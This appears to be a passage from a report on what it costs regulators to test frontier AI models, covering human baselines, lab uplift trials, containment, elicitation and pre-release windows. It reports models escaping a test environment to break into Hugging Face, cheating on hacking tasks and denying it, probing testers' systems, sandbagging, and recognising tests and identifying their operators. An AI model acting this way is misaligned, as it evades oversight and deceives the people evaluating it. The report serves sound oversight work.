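A human baseline measures how people perform on the same tasks as the model. A regulator needs one to interpret a score, for example to conclude that a model can do a week of an engineer's work. It doesn't need one to rerun a developer's test, because it is only comparing one score with another. If the regulator writes its own tasks, nobody else will have measured how long they take people.

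RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research problems, has one of the largest human baselines for tasks of this length. *RE-Bench* (2025) reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, or 568 hours of work, which would cost about $57,000 at $100 an hour (estimate). METR spent over $150,000 on baselines for its study of task length, plus additional money on bounties and the software for running the attempts, the study's author wrote in reply to the HCAST contributor.

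People often fail, which adds to the cost. In RE-Bench, 82% of the experts' attempts scored above zero, but only 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The cost of a baseline is therefore:

**baseline cost = tasks × (successes wanted ÷ success rate) × hours per attempt × hourly pay**

The table applies this to 30 tasks. It assumes that the regulator wants three successes per task, that half of all attempts succeed, and that failures take as long as successes. A month is 167 working hours, as in METR's work.

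| Length of task | One attempt | Six attempts at one task | Baseline for 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $800 | $4,800 | $144,000 |
| 40 hours (a week) | $4,000 | $24,000 | $720,000 |
| 167 hours (a month) | $16,700 | $100,200 | $3.0 million |

All these figures are estimates. The last row is probably too low, because few people with the right skills can leave their jobs for a month to take a test, and those who can may well want more than $100 an hour. If the success rate fell to RE-Bench's 24%, the month-long baseline would cost about $6.3 million.

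If models keep improving at the current rate, regulators will need month-long tasks to test them by about the summer of 2027. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year, and the cost of a human baseline grows in proportion to task length. The computing cost of testing a leading model grows more slowly, perhaps two- or threefold a year. Human baselines could therefore become the most expensive part of testing unless regulators stop measuring them in full.

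METR already uses estimates for some human completion times. Its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) has an appendix on estimating difficulty, and Newsroom America notes that the added tasks have far longer estimated human times than the original set. Estimates save nearly all the money needed to time people on the tasks, but they are open to abuse. One HCAST contributor had to recruit a person to try out a task, and METR paid both of them more if that person reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

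Measured times are also biased because METR usually capped attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successful ones. This excludes slow or unsuccessful participants and makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of doubling, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

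Cheap baselines are therefore good enough to show a regulator how fast models are improving, but not to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours and the model's measured horizon is exactly 40 hours, an error of the size ErnestScribbler considers means the true figure could be 17 hours or 92.

A human baseline can be reused for as long as the tasks are in use, since people don't get much faster at them from one year to the next. But it is becoming harder to find people whose results reflect work without AI. In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning a study of programmers' productivity because wider use of AI had introduced selection effects, so the people or tasks in the study were no longer typical.

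An older AI model can also serve as the comparison, and AISI uses both people and other leading models as comparisons. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Such a comparison is much cheaper than a month-long human baseline, but it shows only that the new model is more useful than the old one, so a regulator would still need to know how dangerous the old one was.

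### Uplift trials in biology

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Such trials may be the most relevant evidence for biological weapons, because a model that answers every virology question correctly is of limited use to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish.

Most published trials have tested planning or analysis, which people can do at a desk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with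 only the internet.

Trials in a real laboratory are much rarer, and most have been short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger one, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

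The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

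So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% (estimate, with a one-sided test at the 5% level).

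The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, whose staff included one of the organizers. That is about $12,400 per participant. METR also says that most of the costs are fixed and that good staff are harder to find than money. If 30% of the cost rises with the number of participants, a trial with 500 people would cost about $3.2 million (estimate).

Nobody could run such a trial for every release. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. METR's post suggests running trials about twice a year, relying on question sets in between, and using each trial to check whether the question sets still predict what people can do. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once a developer has published a model's weights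 (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the developer can't tighten the safeguards on those copies if a trial six months later produces a worrying result.

A regulator can easily add another model to a trial, as METR also argues, but only if it accepts a joint result for all the models. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so the outcome can't be attributed to any one of them. To judge three models separately, a regulator would need three groups, each using a different model, and a fourth without AI. On the same assumption about fixed costs, the estimated total would be about $2.5 million, or $820,000 per model, compared with an estimated $5.7 million for three separate trials.

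The results also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzed the participants' chats and notebooks. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI used the right DNA fragments and the right method in the cloning task, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Much of the trouble came from bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The study also shows how much a regulator can learn from reanalyzing existing records, without a laboratory or new participants.

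Even an inconclusive trial can be worth its cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, so a regulator could help pay for the next one and avoid the year of preparation.

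### Secure test environments

Testers have always needed to keep secrets because they handle unreleased models and, in biology and hacking, results that would help an attacker. AISI hires specialists to try to break into its own systems, limits each group of staff to the information it needs, and gives every company and testing exercise a code name.

Testers now also have to keep the model from getting out of the test environment. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organizations. Axios reported that the models did this autonomously. METR later carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents' behavior. A regulator that runs the same kinds of test on the same models with safeguards off takes on the same risk, and would be accountable for any damage to outsiders.

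The leading models run on their developers' computers, so a regulator normally has to keep at least one connection open and can't take the most obvious precaution, which is to seal the whole test network off from the internet. It can restrict that connection to the model's text and run the agent's tools on sealed machines. Alternatively, the developer can install the model inside a government facility, which might have to be classified for the most sensitive biology and hacking tests. The regulator would then need its own processors. Renting 64 H100s for a month at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $115,000 (estimate). The rental price comes from Hugging Face, but the number of processors is a guess, and the largest models may need many more. Cleared staff and a secure building would add to the cost, though some governments already have both.

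Monitoring is easier to price. In the earlier example of 780 hacking attempts, which cost about $88,000 in tokens, at most 3.9 billion of the 39 billion tokens were new rather than resent text. A second model that read all the new text once, at $8 per million tokens, would cost about $31,000. Two people on duty day and night for a week would cost about $34,000. Together, these estimated costs would add about three quarters to the computing bill. A cheaper monitoring model might miss what a more capable model was doing.

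None of this guarantees containment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter environments and closer monitoring help, but it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders. The equipment for a sealed environment may last for years, but the regulator has to recheck the environment before testing each stronger model.

Containment can also change the score. An agent that could download software or look up documentation during the developer's test will do worse on a sealed network, and the regulator might conclude that the developer had overstated the model's ability. To avoid this, the regulator has to copy the necessary software and web pages into the network and maintain them. By contrast, one AI company suggested that Canal avoid buying unpublished flaws for EquiStamp's hacking test by letting the company's model look for new ones on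 the open internet.

### Borrowing, building and sharing

A regulator can avoid most of these costs by using the developer's tasks. It then pays for little more than installing them, and can still detect small discrepancies in the scores. But the rerun will have the same flaws as the original tests, and the developer may have adjusted the model, deliberately or not, in ways that improve its scores on them. New tasks avoid both problems, but the regulator has to pay for them.

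A regulator spreads the cost of new tasks over the *n* models it tests with them. If *s* institutes share that cost equally and each tests all *n* models, each pays:

**cost per model = running cost + building cost ÷ (n × s)**

The table leaves out the running cost and assumes a single institute. The 30 tasks are the week-long ones from the earlier estimates, which put writing and checking at $240,000 and baselines at $720,000.

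| Item | Building cost | Per model, if used for 5 | Per model, if used for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 private week-long tasks with baselines (estimate) | $960,000 | $192,000 | $96,000 |
| 20 unpublished software flaws (estimate) | $1 million to $2 million | $200,000 to $400,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| One laboratory trial like Active Site's | $1.9 million | $380,000 | $190,000 |

Running the 30 tasks would cost an estimated $41,000 per model, assuming ten attempts at each task, 60 million tokens per attempt and $2.26 per million tokens. Even if it tested ten models, the regulator would spend more than twice as much on building the test as on running it. Ten is optimistic, because if a set of tasks lasts seven months, a regulator testing ten models a year will get through only about six before the tasks become too easy. For the laboratory trial, the columns can only refer to releases that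 rely on the same result, because one trial can't measure ten models separately.

Governments would save money by sharing tasks, and AISI has already begun joint testing with its American counterpart. If two institutes split the cost of the 30 tasks and both used them on six models, each would pay $80,000 per model instead of $160,000. Hugging Face argues for sharing results too, because a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model and publish only a single score that nobody else can build on. It recommends publishing the full records in a common format. This makes sense for public benchmarks, but the full record of a private task includes the task itself, so institutes would have to exchange those records in confidence.

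The developer is the most likely source of a leak, because the regulator sends its tasks to the developer's computers every time it runs them. If the developer keeps the tasks and later trains new models on them, the regulator has spent $960,000 on a test that it can use on that company only once. AISI therefore asks companies to guarantee that they won't log its tests. Such a guarantee costs very little by comparison, but a regulator would find it hard to verify.

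## Expert staff and the work of drawing out a model's abilities

A regulator with good tasks and a secure place to run them still needs people who can get the best performance out of the model. A model may fail a hacking task when it has only a short instruction and a command line, then solve the same task with a better prompt, a debugging tool or a reminder to check its work. Finding these improvements is called elicitation, and it involves a lot of trial and error.

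### How testers find the best set-up

The search starts with a baseline run, in which the model attempts practice tasks with a simple scaffold. AISI keeps its practice tasks separate from the tasks it uses for the final score. If testers tuned their prompts on the final tasks, the prompts might fit only those tasks, and the score would overstate the model's ability.

The testers then read transcripts, the logs of what the agent wrote and did, to find failures they could have prevented. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) categorizes 31 failed runs by an agent using GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using OpenAI's o1. More than a third of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed. Half of the o1 failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it. A better scaffold could help with both problems, for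 instance by interrupting an agent that repeats itself. A failure caused by bad reasoning is more likely to reveal a real limit of the model.

The next step is to change the prompts, tools and scaffold. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, tells researchers to fix the worst failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. Researchers also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. More elaborate set-ups generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticize one another. If attempts keep running out of tokens, the testers raise the token budget. Epoch AI did this in November 2025, raising its budget for a mathematics test tenfold, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

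Testers sometimes also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on tasks like those in the test. This can bring out abilities that prompts miss, but for most leading models it requires the developer's cooperation. After each change, the testers rerun the practice tasks. Once the scores stop rising, they run the final tasks with the best set-up.

### Knowing when to stop

If a score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI therefore plots scores against token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. The same check works for repeated attempts. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in one run, and 49% at least once in 16 runs. Each doubling of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the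 one before, which suggests that further runs would add little.

A plateau of this kind applies only to the methods the testers have tried. A new tool could still raise the score sharply, even if more attempts may have stopped helping. Small gains are also hard to detect. With 78 tasks and ten attempts at each, the margin of error for comparing two runs is about 4 percentage points, so a tester could dismiss five 2-point improvements in a row as luck and miss a total gain of 10 points.

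Two teams reaching similar scores independently would be better evidence, as would transcripts in which the remaining failures all look like real limits. Even then, the result depends on who did the work. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers as standing in for a user who tries to get dangerous work out of a model. Two engineers with two weeks can stand in for a small criminal group, but probably not for a state's intelligence agency. Before it changed its name in February 2025, AISI wrote that it was still far from being able to claim it came close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

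### How much the set-up changes the score

AISI says the gains from good elicitation are comparable to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much compute. Experiments that keep the model and tasks the same and change something else provide more striking evidence. In the table, the GAIA results come from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), and the result for machine limits comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Epoch AI collected the other results.

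| What changed | Test | Model | Largest difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | GAIA, medium difficulty | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 |
| Scaffold | GAIA, medium difficulty | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 11 |
| Software connection to the model | tau-bench (customer service) | A MiniMax model | 23 |
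| Memory and processor limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | A Claude model | 6 |

Starace tested five models with three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting, the second had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

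Part of the 28-point gap may come from the web tools, because the simple loop had different ones from the other two scaffolds. The figure also excludes runs that hit a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points, so a technical problem can hide half of an effect.

The best scaffold differs from model to model, so a regulator can't use the same one for every company. A better scaffold doesn't always cost more, though. In Starace's experiment, the cheapest combination of model and scaffold was also the most accurate on the harder questions.

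Older results show equally large effects. Starace cites a comparison from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Elicitation may matter less for tests of whether a model behaves safely. Starace also cites a large comparison of six leading models in which scaffolds made little difference to safety scores as long as the question format stayed the same.

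### When a rerun gives a different number

The best-known mismatch involves o3 and FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rivals were scoring around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

A TechCrunch story reprinted by BusinessGhana gives several possible reasons why OpenAI's and Epoch's results differed. Epoch thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power. The two may also have used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. The model had changed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December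 preview.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 15 points came from each cause, but differences in set-up could account for the whole gap, because OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers, and it now rescales old scores so that a model that solves every sound problem gets 100%. On that scale, the two results become about 18% and 44% (an estimate that assumes errors were equally common in both sets), so the faulty problems do not explain the gap.

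The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% when the model could run Python code, and Epoch got 11%. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch gave similar explanations and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

Developers can also struggle to match a published score. Anthropic's first results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its machines. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic concluded that differences of less than 3 points between models deserve skepticism unless the set-ups match. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the connection to the model was slower at busy times. Anthropic hadn't measured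 this effect, but an outside tester would find it hard to avoid.

Reruns of simple question sets usually come close to the published scores. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with published scores for eight models from eight developers, and found no statistically significant differences. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves. Six of these were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference across the seven was only about 1 point. The comparison could have missed a discrepancy of 4 or 5 points, so it rules out only large exaggerations. It is still good evidence that most mismatches on agent tests come from differences in set-up, because a developer willing to invent scores could have done so just as easily on GPQA.

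A developer's published figure can also change. Fortune (2026) found that a score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, another set of puzzles, rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99% in the published version. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 99.9%, though only with a particular, powerful set-up.

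A mismatch therefore does not prove that a developer misreported anything. To make the comparison fair, a regulator needs the exact model version, task list, prompts, scaffold code, tools, reasoning setting, token budget, number of attempts, machine limits and scoring program. The task list can be shorter than the full test. OpenAI, for example, once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its machines.

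Working out the cause afterwards is expensive. If the two set-ups differ in five ways and the regulator changes one at a time, it has to repeat the test five times. For the 78 hacking tasks priced earlier, that would cost an estimated $50,000 to $450,000 in tokens, whereas the developer could hand over the settings for almost nothing.

The regulator should first rerun the test with the developer's settings to verify the reported score, and then do its own elicitation to see whether the model can score higher. If the model does much better in the second test, the developer may have reported its result honestly but underestimated the danger.

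### The team

This work needs several kinds of specialist. Engineers install the tasks, copy the developer's settings and do most of the elicitation. Hacking specialists suggest tools and check whether an apparent break-in was real. For biology and chemistry, scientists question the model, grade its answers and check the automatic grading. Some need security clearance because the details of how to make a weapon are secret. Statisticians choose the samples and calculate the margins of error, and transcript readers look for faults and cheating.

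Testing institutes rarely publish how many person-weeks an evaluation takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the clearest figure. METR spent around two to three engineer-weeks developing the set-up for each of two models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models in the study used the same scaffold with minor changes at most. METR calls this a limited effort and says some models may be more capable than its results show.

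The table gives estimates of the staff time for rerunning the 78 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each. The elicitation row comes from METR's figure, and the other rows are guesses.

| Work | Staff | Person-weeks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Installing tasks and matching the developer's settings | Engineers | 2 to 3 |
| Elicitation | Engineers | 2 to 3 |
| Checking successes and suggesting tools | Hacking specialists | 1 to 2 |
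| Reading transcripts | Trained readers | 1 to 5 |
| Choosing samples and analyzing results | Statistician | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7 to 14** |

If each employee costs $350,000 a year including overheads and works 46 weeks, staff for the test would cost an estimated $53,000 to $107,000. The tokens would cost an estimated $10,000 to $90,000, so staff may well cost more than computing. A second model would take less time to test, because the engineers would already have installed the tasks.

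Biology evaluations need fewer machines but more experts. If all five biologists worked throughout the 16-hour biology exercise in Anthropic's September system card, it took 80 hours of their time, or two person-weeks, not counting the other specialists and the graders.

AISI does as much of the work as it can before it receives a model. Staff write and approve the experiments in advance, including a draft of the report, and leave only the final prompts and settings until they have access. But they can't finish elicitation without the model, so the engineers are busiest after access begins, when they have the least time.

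### Hiring them

Regulators compete for expert staff with the companies they oversee. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, found that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn over $1 million. Paying ten people $1 million each would cost a regulator $10 million a year.

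The office had hiring problems besides pay. The process took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance nationalities. It still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. It had nevertheless attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI.

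AISI could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the EU office for AISI in 2025. This freedom in pay and hiring therefore seems to help a good deal, even for an institute that can't match company salaries.

The United States has the same difficulty. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology official, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted an organization that talented people would join for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

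Short stints would bring in people with recent experience of leading models. But AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and much of that craft would leave with each person. Some testers would also expect to work next for the companies whose models they were testing, so a regulator would need rules about who tests which models.

### Letting AI do part of the work

AI models might ease the staffing problem by doing much of this work themselves, and they can already improve scaffolds. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), models had 12 hours to do well at a dungeon-exploration game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 17.1 when it spent all the time revising its solution, and 22.4 when it could use some of that time to rewrite its scaffold. GPT-5.4 rose from 9.9 to 13.3, also a gain of about a third. A regulator could use this method to replace some of METR's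 two to three engineer-weeks. But a game gives constant feedback, which many safety tests do not, and engineers would still have to make sure the model improved its scaffold using only practice tasks.

Reading transcripts is the other obvious job to automate, because people can't read them all in full. A hacking attempt that used its whole token budget could produce about 5 million tokens of new text, which would take an estimated 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even skimming 780 transcripts for 15 minutes each would take 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

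Somebody has to check agents' successes, because agents cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. If a developer counts successes achieved by cheating and the regulator doesn't, their scores will differ even when everything else matches.

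AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating by models. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified. It may still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and this triggered a security alert.

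AISI still relies partly on people when the stakes are high. After an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project in July 2026, AISI reviewed 122 runs using automated scanning, which took hours, and then expert reading, which took days. Most runs had gone as intended, but the reviewers found 19 problem cases in 10 of the 122 runs.

A regulator can check an automated reader by sampling the transcripts it clears. If people read *n* of those and find no problems, then with 95% confidence the share of problem transcripts among the ones the reader cleared is at most about:

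**highest likely share missed = 3/n**

Suppose the automated reader flags 78 of the 780 transcripts, and people skim those and another 78 chosen at random from the rest. This takes 39 hours instead of 195. If the random sample contains no problems, up to about 4% of the 702 cleared transcripts, or 27, could still contain one. That is good enough for checking an average score. If a single success would push the model past a danger threshold, it is much less reassuring, and people should also read every run scored as a success.

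Automatic grading needs the same kind of check. AISI has human experts score some answers and uses their scores to calibrate the grading model. In July 2025 it also published a statistical method for measuring how reliable such graders are. Automation reduces routine reading, but the regulator still has to employ experts who can tell when the grading model is wrong.

### When the model suspects a test

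Elicitation is harder if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model that recognizes a test may sandbag or behave more safely than it otherwise would.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A year earlier, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. The tests differed, so the figures don't form a precise trend, but the increase is too large for those differences alone to explain.

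Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers reduced models' awareness of being tested, and decreased when they strengthened it. A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but a good score from such a model may make it look safer than it is.

A model may recognize that it is being tested, and rerunning the test does not solve this problem because the model may recognize it again. The regulator needs specialists who can make the test look like ordinary use. This is difficult. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source program for alignment testing, to simulate realistic working environments. In a separate exercise in April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from finding out where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators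 was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

Staff also have to read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and ideally compare its behavior when it is more and less suspicious. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognized a test, so reading their reasoning may become less useful. Two engineers spending four weeks making one test environment more realistic would cost about $61,000 (estimate, at the same yearly cost per employee), and they might have to redo much of the work if the next model detected an unrealistic detail they had missed.

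## Time and access before a model is released

A regulator can prepare tasks and hire staff in advance, but it can't finish the work without the model, and the developer decides when to provide access. The time an outside tester has with a model before release (the pre-release window) therefore limits what a regulator can check, even with a large budget.

### How long testers get

Developers often leave these testing windows out of their reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the ones that had become public by April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table gives the entries for 2025 and 2026 and two later cases. CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing center.

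| Release | Model | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Under a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
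| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISSI | One week |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISSI | One week |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None |

Evaluators typically get about a week with a model before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5 was available for that long. METR received it four weeks before release and took three weeks to evaluate it.

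In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The shortest windows in the table are all from 2026, which is consistent with that, but this doesn't confirm a trend because the table covers different testers and only the windows that someone chose to publish. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024, so very short windows also aren't new.

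Testers may be unable to conclude anything if they have too little time. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Apollo did test GPT-6 Astra in the three days it had, and OpenAI reports the results in the system card. The model rarely misbehaved, but it often suspected that it was being tested. For this reason and because testing was so short, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Readers who skim the card will see that an outside body tested the model but may miss that it reached almost no conclusion.

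### What fits into a window

A model's writing speed limits how quickly it can finish an attempt. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes about 28 hours to write 10 million tokens in one attempt. If the developer offers a mode that is 2.5 times as fast, paying for it would cut this to about 11 hours.

Most of a large token budget is earlier text that is sent to the model again, and a model reads much faster than it writes. If output makes up 3% of a budget of 50 million tokens, as in the earlier cost estimates, the model writes 1.5 million tokens, which takes a little over four hours. Reading and waiting for programs to finish would add to that.

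The set of 78 hacking tasks needs 780 of these attempts, and they can run side by side only if the developer permits it. Developers set a rate limit, a cap on how many tokens a customer can use per minute. The shortest possible time for the whole test is:

**days needed = total tokens ÷ (tokens allowed per minute × 1,440)**

The estimates below assume that every attempt uses its full budget and that resent text counts towards the limit.

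| Attempts running at once | Rate limit needed (tokens per minute) | Days for all 780 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 million | 135 |
| 10 | 2 million | 14 |
| 50 | 10 million | 2.7 |

Testers told Axios that they often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reach the cap. If five testers share a limit of 2 million tokens a minute equally, each can run two attempts at once, and the hacking test takes 68 days. Raising the limit for a few days is probably the cheapest way to improve outside testing. The developer gives up some computing capacity, but the regulator pays for the tokens either way. Testers can also save time by running fewer attempts where the answer is already clear. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough.

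Some single attempts take much longer than four hours. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Those 41 hours would fill more than half of a three-day window. Astra could already divide the work among as many as 64 helper agents, so a larger computing budget might not have sped it up much.

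As with the faulty browser, testers often discover a mistake in a task only when they look at the results, and then they have to fix it and run the task again. Extra engineers can speed up the repair but not the run that reveals the mistake. Elicitation is similarly slow because each round starts from the failures of the last. Trials with people take even longer. The eight weeks of laboratory sessions in Active Site's trial would not fit into any window in the table.

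The next table shows an estimated schedule for the 78 hacking tasks, assuming that about three people work on them, the rate limit allows 50 to 100 attempts at once, and the regulator has installed the tasks beforehand.

| Step | Working days (estimate) | Would more money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the model, trial runs, fixing tasks | 2 to 3 | A little |
| Rerun with the developer's settings | 1 to 3 | Yes, if the rate limit rises too |
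| Three rounds of elicitation | 6 to 9 | A little |
| Final run with the best set-up | 1 to 3 | Yes, if the rate limit rises too |
| Checking transcripts and analyzing results | 3 to 5 | Yes, with more readers |
| **Total** | **13 to 23** | |

The total is close to the EU code's 20 business days. Without elicitation and the second full run, the work would take 6 to 11 days. A regulator with a typical one-week window might therefore be able to check the developer's score, but could not find out how much more the model can do. The regulator could cover biology and other subjects in the same period by hiring more teams, provided they don't all compete for the same rate limit.

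### The access a rerun needs

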